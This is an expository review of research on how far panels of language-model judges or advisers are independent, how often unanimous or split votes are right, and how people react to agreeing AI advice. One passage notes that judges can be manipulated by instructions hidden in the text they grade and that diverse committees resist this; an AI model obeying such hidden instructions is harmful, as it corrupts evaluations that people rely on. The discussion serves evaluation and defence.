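Other papers report similar or lower figures. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. A panel of 16 votes was worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) found that five models were worth 1.6 independent votes. Both calculations use the correlation between the judges' votes, not the correlation between their errors. Two competent judges will often vote alike because they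 are both right, so these figures probably overstate how dependent the judges are.

### What the nine judges achieved

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had voted independently. He simulated judges that confused one label with another as often as the real judges did, and he let these error rates vary with how much people disagreed about an item. The table includes RewardBench, a fourth test in which judges pick the better of two AI answers.

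| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If the judges were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item in 1,000.

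The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. If they were independent, about 0.02% of these verdicts would have been wrong, but one in eleven was. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items that divided the judges. It was also stronger evidence than two votes would be, because by the counting rule two agreeing judges of this quality would be right roughly 80% of the time. The effective number describes the panel's average precision, so it can't replace the margin in that rule.

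Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' output made almost no difference. When Kohli had the judges reason step by step before answering, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### The best judge and weighted votes

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other three datasets. However, Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it, and the best judge on one task may be mediocre on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI but was right on only 68.3% of MNLI items, fewer than the panel. The panel also beat the average judge on MNLI by 4.5 points, so a vote offers some protection to people who don't know which judge to trust.

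Kohli then tried to improve on the simple majority vote. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, lowered accuracy to 70.7% on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI.

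Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel, but his results support a narrower claim. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies were so similar that weights based on them were nearly equal.

Stronger weights worked better in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, by Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Three judges, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, decided whether other models' answers were correct. A simple majority was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also penalising dependent judges raised it only to 88.2%. If the panel accepts an answer whenever more than half the weight favours it, weights can change a three-judge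 verdict only by letting one judge overrule the other two. The gain therefore came mostly from trusting a better judge.

### Ambiguous items and the human comparison

Many of Kohli's items had no clear answer. He drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third, and for 22 of them fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. If the judges all chose a reasonable minority reading, Kohli counted this as a shared error.

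Ambiguity can't explain most of the dependence, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. The effective number was even lower on RewardBench, which has definite correct answers.

People seem to be more independent than the models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a mean correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. He had no record of which person gave which label, so he drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100. The comparison also favours people, because the majority human label is treated as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake doesn't count as a shared error.

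None of the nine judges is among the strongest models as of October 2026, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to current panels. All four tests also had a fixed set of answers, and judges that grade essays or code might share more or fewer mistakes.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, which mostly used questions with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

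More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model predicts about 14 points more agreement for two language models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer adds 2 points. On the second leaderboard, accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

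**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions, and the expected agreement includes this overlap. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference for an answer counts differently from certainty.

A judge can favor a model similar to itself even when the two come from different companies. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that gives the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer correct. If all the judges on a panel share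 the mistake, the panel will approve it too.

The trend with accuracy is harder to interpret. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, and the ones they still miss may have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Models could then agree more on their errors without becoming more alike. Neither paper's baseline rules this out, because both treat all wrong options as equally attractive.

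### Hard questions and dependence beyond difficulty

Judges' errors can correlate simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 50% of the time on the hard ones, and for any given question the judges err independently. Across all questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.19, because a question that one judge gets wrong is probably hard. Nine such judges are worth 3.6 independent votes. Their majority is right on nearly every easy question but only half the hard ones, or 75% overall. If each judge were right 70% of the time on every question, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

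Judges show dependence beyond difficulty when they fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicts. A person who doesn't know how hard her question is should trust agreement less, whether the judges fail together because of difficulty alone or because of this further dependence. A developer can reduce the further dependence by replacing one of two similar judges, but that won't help with a question that is hard for every available model.

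Kohli used human disagreement to measure difficulty. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The shuffle preserves only the correlation that comes from difficulty measured this way, so such difficulty accounts for little of the total. He also calculated that difficulty explained 7% of the accuracy gap on MNLI when he divided the items into three levels, and 13.5% when he used ten. Across all the datasets, it explained at most about a third. However, a sentence that people find easy can be hard for every language model, and this method would count the resulting errors as dependence beyond difficulty.

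Kuai and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how models performed. They tested 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair of models, they used the failure rate of the other 16 to estimate how hard a question was, and then how likely each of the two was to get it wrong. If these probabilities are 20% and 30%, independent models should both fail 6% of the time. They added up the joint failures beyond this rate and gave more weight to easy questions, where two failures are more surprising.

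Kuai and colleagues similarly allowed for tempting wrong options. If three quarters of the other failing models chose one wrong option and a quarter chose another, two independent models that both fail should choose the same option about 62% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Only agreement above that level counts as evidence of dependence. Even with these stricter baselines, they found dependence within model families and between some leading models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

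Kuai and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness to Kohli's. A blind spot shared by nearly all 18 models makes a question look hard, so it may not be counted as dependence. Kohli's method is therefore more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust a unanimous panel, since a blind spot common to every model would mislead them. Kuai and colleagues' method is more useful for deciding which judges to combine. Neither method measures difficulty exactly, so some of the dependence they report may still come from hard questions.

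### Possible causes of shared mistakes

Researchers have suggested many reasons why models fail together. Hirsch and colleagues' list includes shared training data, similar architectures, tuning on human feedback and common benchmarks. Developers also train models on other models' output, which can pass on errors.

In Kohli's data, judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than an average group of seven from the original panel.

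Manrique and colleagues found that the models in their test of Colombian law also grouped by capability more than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers measured how often models chose the same option, including the correct one, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their errors were unrelated.

Some shared mistakes come from the questions, so even models with entirely separate training could make them together. Among the hardest questions about Colombian law, some referred to a document the models had not received, and one was about a court ruling issued after their training. For others, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a specific option. One question contained a contradiction that the expert reviewers had missed.

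The judges in Kohli's experiment also shared a tendency to label items "contradiction" too often. This accounted for about half of the MNLI items that all nine got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The tendency could come from training data, tuning or both. These studies compare existing models, so they can't separate the causes as well as an experiment that trained otherwise identical models on different data could.

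### Predicting which models will fail together

A developer could choose judges with different weaknesses by comparing their errors on questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models' ordinary writing could also show which ones have different weaknesses. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them in much less space together than separately. They then removed the part of this similarity that came only from the models using each character about equally often.

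Models whose writing shared fewer patterns shared fewer failures on ten other benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on every benchmark. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared failure.

This consistency is impressive because the writing prompts were unrelated to the benchmark questions. But a correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings, so the method can't reliably pick out a good pair. Tieman and Markou also didn't test whether panels of dissimilar models are more accurate. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, panels with eight votes from each of two models did about as well as panels with all 16 votes from one model.

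### When a panel beats its best member

In the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of 305 multiple-choice questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to correlated errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the dependence between models made the vote less accurate.

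Manrique and colleagues also conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the best models. The vote scored about 10 points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. They note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and take this as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

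A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge, even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right 87% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one. With three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) similarly concludes, from 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and a test on digital forensics, that equal votes help most when models are about equally accurate and have different strengths. In the forensics test, where the two most accurate models differed widely in accuracy, adding the weaker one helped only if it received between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

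| Test | Judges | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues: Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*: best of ten panels | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Hirsch and colleagues: local models, first instructions | 5 | 73% | 76% |
| Hirsch and colleagues: local models, revised instructions | 5 | 85% | 85% |
| Hirsch and colleagues: online models | 4 | 86% | 84% |

*All figures are accuracy.*

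*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and formed every panel of three from the best five. The most accurate panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, and the researchers could identify that panel only after seeing the results. Debate worked less well than voting, and every debate scored between 0.7 and 3.3 points below its strongest participant.

Hirsch and colleagues report the clearest case of a panel beating its best member. Their models decided whether software packages use cryptography, and the researchers checked 390 packages by hand. A majority vote of four online models from three companies was right on 86% of packages, while the best individual models were right on 84%. The difference is about eight packages, so it could be due to chance. But the four models had similar accuracies, between 81% and 84%, and made different kinds of mistakes. One of the Gemini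 models flagged too many packages and the Mistral model missed too many, so their errors could partly cancel out.

After Hirsch and colleagues revised the instructions, three of the five local models became more accurate and the other two stayed the same. DeepSeek R1 improved the most, from 67% to 85%. The vote then matched the best model's accuracy and narrowly beat it on F1, a score that combines the share of relevant packages a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. The final scores come from the same 390 packages the researchers used to revise the instructions, so both the models and the vote would probably do somewhat worse on new packages.

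A panel may also have benefits beyond average accuracy. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), committees of different models make errors independent enough for voting to help, and they are harder to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text they are judging. An attacker who knows how to fool one judge must still fool a majority. This protection is also weaker when the judges are alike, since a trick that works on one may work on the others.

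## People advised by several AI systems

A person who asks several models the same question has to weigh the answers herself and can ignore them, whereas a program counts the votes of a developer's judges. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) mentions TeamAI, a workspace that sends one prompt to several language models and shows their answers side by side. Google's Bard could return three answers at once, according to *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), but all three came from the same system. In both cases, agreement can look like confirmation even when the answers share a mistake, as those of Kohli's nine judges often did.

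### One, three or five advisers

For the first of two studies, Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions, all of the same kind. Some read profiles from American census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

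In each trial, the participant read a profile, gave a first answer and rated her confidence in it. She then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, each with a short explanation. To check that she was reading, the researchers asked her to pick out the features each adviser had relied on. Finally, she answered again and could change her mind. Comparing the two answers shows what the advice changed.

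The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make predictions using a series of questions about the profile. The researchers trained them on 500 other cases and kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases (70%). GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into ordinary prose. Participants' own first answers were right 64% of the time on average, slightly less often than the advisers.

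People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was about 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Accuracy was not significantly higher with five advisers than with one on any task.

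Tsuchiya and Baba's data are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that larger panels bring no further benefit, because each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 people. On the dating task, five advisers came close to a significant advantage over one (p = 0.064). The experiment gives some reason to prefer three advisers to one, but little reason to think five are worse than three.

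People also ignored a lot of good advice. Anyone who copied a single adviser throughout would have been right on 70% of cases, but the typical participant in the dating task did worse, even with three advisers.

### Unanimous and divided panels

The effect of adding advisers depended heavily on whether they agreed. With three advisers on the income task, participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 44% when they were split.

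| Advisers for and against the majority's answer | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

*How often participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it, in Tsuchiya and Baba's first study.*

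Participants were more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, when all three advisers agreed. When the majority was right about someone's income and participants were initially wrong, they switched 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. Participants also overrelied on wrong advice by giving up correct answers. When the majority was wrong, they kept a correct first answer only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous, compared with 60% if it was split.

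People were less likely to switch to the majority's answer when one of the five AI systems disagreed. On the reoffending task, they switched 67% of the time when the five were unanimous and 38% of the time when the split was 4 to 1. The drop was similar on the dating task, but smaller and not significant on the income task. With a 4 to 1 split, final answers were still more accurate than first answers on all three tasks. With a 3 to 2 split, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people became less confident on two of them.

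Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a near-even split confuses people and overloads them with information. Such a split also provides little evidence, so even someone who handled the conflicting explanations perfectly would have gained little. By the counting rule, three independent advisers against two provide no more evidence than one adviser. A participant who is right 64% of the time and agrees with the two should give the majority only a 57% chance of being right.

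The table also suggests that people do not judge the evidence by the margin alone. Under the counting rule, votes of 3 to 0 and 4 to 1 are equally strong evidence, yet participants switched more often for the 3 to 0 vote on every task. Among the three rows with a margin of 1, switching fell each time the panel grew and gained a dissenter. This reaction is reasonable in one respect, since a split panel is a sign that the question is hard. But if the advisers might share a cause of error, one dissenter can make the rest more credible. These participants showed no sign of reasoning that way.

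These comparisons need some caution because the researchers randomly assigned the number of advisers but not how they voted. The trees tended to agree on easier cases. On the income task, participants with three advisers rated their confidence at 3.90 on a scale from 0 to 6 before seeing a unanimous panel, and 3.47 before seeing a split one. They did not yet know how the advisers would vote, so the profiles must have differed. People who get an easy case wrong may also recognise their mistake as soon as they read an explanation, whether it comes from one adviser or three. Differences in case difficulty could therefore explain part of the gap between 84% and 44%.

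Two of the published averages limit how often a unanimous panel could have been right. In income cases where all three advisers contradicted a participant, participants followed the panel 84% of the time and gave the right final answer 57% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so the panel was right in at most 73% of these cases (the 57% plus the 16% in which participants did not follow it) and at least 41% (57% minus 16%). Three independent advisers of this quality should be right about 88% of the time when they contradict a person who is right 64% of the time. For a unanimous panel of five on the same task, the upper limit is 68%, compared with more than 97% if the advisers were independent.

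The trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some misleading patterns. Participants could not see this, and they treated a unanimous panel as strong evidence in the cases where they should have given their own first answer more weight than the vote suggested.

### Agreement within one model

An experiment can remove the problem of easy and hard cases by choosing cases so that agreement predicts nothing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this with used cars in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each listing and, in separate calls, judged the price from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half also saw the two partial verdicts.

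Three independent car experts decided which prices were reasonable. The researchers then selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the partial verdicts agreed or disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence of whether the advice was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1).

| Partial verdicts | Shown to participants? | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
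|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing partial verdicts that agreed made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing ones that conflicted changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that people would find the partial verdicts most useful when they conflicted.

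Seeing agreement still raised participants' accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was usually right and they had been too sceptical of it. Across the whole experiment, they rejected correct advice in about 21% of trials and wrong advice in about 10%, so rejecting advice was about twice as likely to cause an error as to prevent one. But the same increase in following advice would have lowered their accuracy if the model had been right less than about 58% of the time. Agreement helped participants by making them more likely to follow a model that was more accurate than they were, but it did not help them tell its good advice from its bad advice.

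Calling this response irrational would be harsh, because nobody told participants that agreement was uninformative and they received no feedback from which to learn it. Among listings that nobody had selected, a price may well be more likely to be right if both the photographs and the specifications support it. But the experiment does show that people gave weight to agreement without any evidence that it deserved weight. The two partial verdicts also came from a single model, so one error about the German car market could have affected both. Participants may have counted one source twice, like the readers of four articles that all cited one economist.

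People can see the same kind of agreement by asking one model the same question repeatedly. Swoopes and colleagues had 19 members of a university use two versions of a display, one showing a single GPT-4 answer to a question and the other showing ten. Participants rated the model after each version. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, on how human the model seemed or on how demanding the task felt. Most participants were postgraduates, and the sample was so small that the study could have detected only a large effect.

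The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One participant, who had read ten explanations of why Jupiter is denser than Saturn, thought their consistency meant the model might be using a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Inconsistency could also be useful. A participant who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and said a single answer would have been easier to trust.

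That puzzle also shows why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so only Clarissa has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira. Some contradict themselves a sentence or two later, but a reader who counted opening lines would have found a large majority for the wrong person. Asking one model the same question ten times can reveal uncertainty but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

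### A second opinion that disagrees

An earlier paper, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), found almost the reverse of the result with used cars. Disagreement changed people's decisions, but agreement did not make them more willing to follow the AI. American crowd workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They saw the predictions of a language model that was right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another worker's opinion of each review. Depending on the group, this opinion agreed with the model on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

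Second opinions made people less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. The effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the model most often, statistical estimates imply that a disagreement lowered a typical participant's chance of following correct advice from 87% to 67%, and of following wrong advice from 79% to 55%. Agreement did not significantly raise either figure. When the model was wrong, people were slightly less likely to follow it after seeing another worker agree with it.

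Accuracy did not improve, largely because the second opinions were poor. In the group with the least agreement, they contradicted the model on about 14 of the 20 reviews, although the model was wrong on only five, so at least nine of the contradictions must have been mistakes. Participants did not know this, and the second opinions often led them away from a correct answer.

One likely reason that disagreement mattered for film reviews and not for used cars is the number of verdicts on the screen. When a worker contradicted the model, the participant saw one opinion on each side. In the car experiment, the overall verdict had to match one of the two partial verdicts whenever those disagreed, so the advice still had a two-to-one majority. Agreement may have had little effect on the film reviews because a typical participant already followed the model's correct advice 87% of the time without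 it. Car buyers followed correct advice only about 70% of the time, which left more room to persuade them.

Lu and colleagues' second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Some participants heard that it came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model, though all the opinions came from workers. The label had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the first model. This suggests that people treat a second AI much as they treat a second person, at least on a task that either can do. Two of the four groups that received second opinions, one with each label, were significantly less accurate than participants who received none.

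In a third experiment, with 336 people, the researchers let some participants request second opinions and gave a control group none. Participants who asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, followed wrong advice less often than similar people in the control group and did not reject correct advice more often. This is promising for interfaces that offer further answers on request, but the people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

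### Information or social pressure

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people join a majority because they think it is more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they join it to be accepted or to avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people who heard everyone else give the same obviously wrong answer to a visual question repeated it in 37% of trials on average. Because the question was so easy, social pressure is a natural explanation. It is a less natural explanation when the majority consists of AI systems, which don't feel disappointment when someone disagrees with them.

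Normative and informational conformity can both lead people to switch to the majority's answer, so switching alone doesn't show which one occurred. Tsuchiya and Baba tried to separate them with a final questionnaire, which included questions about whether participants had felt pressure from the AI and whether it had seemed more intelligent than they were. They then tested whether people who gave higher ratings had also switched more often. They took a correlation with pressure as a sign of normative conformity and one with intelligence as a sign of informational conformity.

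Perceived pressure correlated with switching only among people with five advisers on the reoffending task (r = 0.42). Perceived intelligence correlated with switching among people with three advisers on the same task (r = 0.43) and in one group on the income task. The paper's table reports the income result for the group with five advisers (r = 0.48), but its text reports it for the group with three. Neither rating correlated significantly with switching among people with one adviser.

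This is weak evidence for either kind of conformity. The researchers calculated 18 correlations in groups of about 30, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance. The direction of cause is also unclear, because someone who has switched many times may decide afterwards that the AI must be clever.

On a scale from 0 to 6, perceived pressure averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 with several AI advisers, and between 1.2 and 1.4 with one. Most people evidently felt little pressure, and several advisers did not feel much pushier than one. A few people described feeling pressure in their comments, including one who wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Another person said that the majority had simply seemed more likely to be correct.

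Tsuchiya and Baba's second study is a better test of whether people yield to something like peer pressure. They gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, and recruited 88 new people to use them. Such pressure should have made people follow these advisers more than the plain ones, but neither accuracy nor how often people followed the majority differed significantly on any task. On the income task, people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel switched more often, so a minority may respond to it socially.

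Another approach is to compare questions of fact with questions of preference. Agreement among a majority is evidence about a fact, but not about a person's own preferences. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that a majority of AI agents changed people's opinions fastest and furthest on informative tasks, which concern what is true. The changes were smaller and less consistent on normative tasks, which concern preferences. Informational conformity would produce this pattern. The distinction also helps to explain an earlier study, cited by Tsuchiya and Baba, in which people did not seem to take agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. The agents in that study were debating social issues, which had no correct answer.

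The used-car result supports the same conclusion. People are unlikely to want to please two assessments of a car by one model, but they were persuaded when the assessments agreed. Mishra and colleagues consider it plausible that people were following a majority even when in doubt, but say that their experiment can't establish this. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people who follow agreeing AIs do so because they think agreement means the answer is right.

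People who treat agreement among AI advisers as information should give it less weight after learning that the advisers share their training data, or after seeing that unanimous panels are wrong as often as divided ones. People who yield to pressure would have no reason to change. Mishra and colleagues propose testing this with experiments that vary how independent the sources are, how many of them agree and whether their agreement predicts a correct answer.

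Lu and colleagues came close to the first of these by accident. They told participants that the second AI model had been trained with a different algorithm, a reason to expect somewhat different mistakes. But they had no comparison group that was told the two models used the same algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether participants took the difference into account.

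## Deciding whether to accept an answer on which AI models vote

An evaluator has to decide whether a chatbot was correct when it told a user that two medicines are safe to take together. She is not a pharmacist, so she asks several AI models to judge the answer. People often follow a unanimous panel even when it is wrong, so she needs to find out how often votes like this one are right.

### What a split means if the models are independent

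Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often an ideal panel should disagree. In their model, every adviser answers a yes-or-no question independently and with the same accuracy. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet the panel is visibly divided on about 61% of them. Some dissent is normal because the advisers make an average of two mistakes per question between them.

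A narrow split is still a reason for doubt. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the majority is right on about 94% of questions. But when the vote is 8 to 6, the counting rule gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, that the majority is right, which is a probability of 84.5%.

As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. Which does so faster depends on each adviser's accuracy, *p*. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly *p*, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). These rates are equal when:

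**p = 2 × √(p × (1 − p)), which gives p = 0.8**

If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split, however large the panel is. Below 80%, a visible split becomes at least as likely once the panel is large enough, starting at 32 advisers if each is right 75% of the time, 14 at 70% and 6 at 60%.

A panel can be worth trusting even if its advisers are less than 80% accurate. A divided panel can have a correct majority, and enlarging a panel of advisers who are each right 70% of the time still makes its majority more reliable. The 80% boundary applies when a panel counts as divided once the minority reaches a fixed number of advisers. The boundary is lower if the minority must instead reach a fixed share of the panel.

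These figures assume that every question is equally hard. Sasahara and colleagues also consider 14 advisers who are right 89% of the time on half of the questions and 51% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but an 8 to 6 vote almost always comes from the harder half, so the majority in such a vote is right about 52% of the time. An evaluator who knew only the average accuracy would expect 84.5%.

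### Agreement within one model and between models

The simplest way to get many votes is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course had collected this way. They asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (2025) each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

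Models that repeated the same answer more often were right more often, but only weakly so (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59). The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate overall. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35%.

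Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model's errors fell on each option, chance would produce about five matches. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar, while those for Claude Opus 4.7 were not statistically significant. Ding's figures imply that when GPT-4.1 agreed with Haiku or Sonnet, their shared answer was wrong at least a third of the time. This was a small exploratory test, and Ding suspects that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

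*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a more favourable view of agreement. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the same problems once, without seeing one another's work.

| Test | Panel's most common answer is right | Share of unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
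| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, ten options) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

All 16 unanimous answers on AIME were correct, but with such a small sample, the true error rate could be as high as 17%. Unanimity was clearly strong evidence of a correct answer on MATH-500, however.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they emphasise different tasks. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently rarely give the same one. A multiple-choice question has only a few, and on MMLU-Pro 30% of the panel's unanimous answers were wrong. The GPQA results are hard to compare because Liu's methods section describes grading by letter, but the examples of errors are free-text answers.

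Ding asked whether agreement justifies trusting an answer, while Liu mainly asked whether agreement between models is better than other ways of choosing among 12 solutions written by one model. On AIME 2024, using the panel's answers to choose a solution gave the correct answer on 17 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions. A panel can therefore be the best available way to choose an answer and still be too unreliable for its choice to be accepted without checking.

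### Measuring what each vote is worth

Instead of assuming independence, the evaluator can measure how often her own panel is right:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones she has to judge in topic, difficulty and format.
2. Give them to the same models with the same instructions, and record how often the majority is right for each vote split.
3. Use these rates, not the independence formula, to decide which splits to accept.
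4. Send the other cases to someone or something that can check them more closely.
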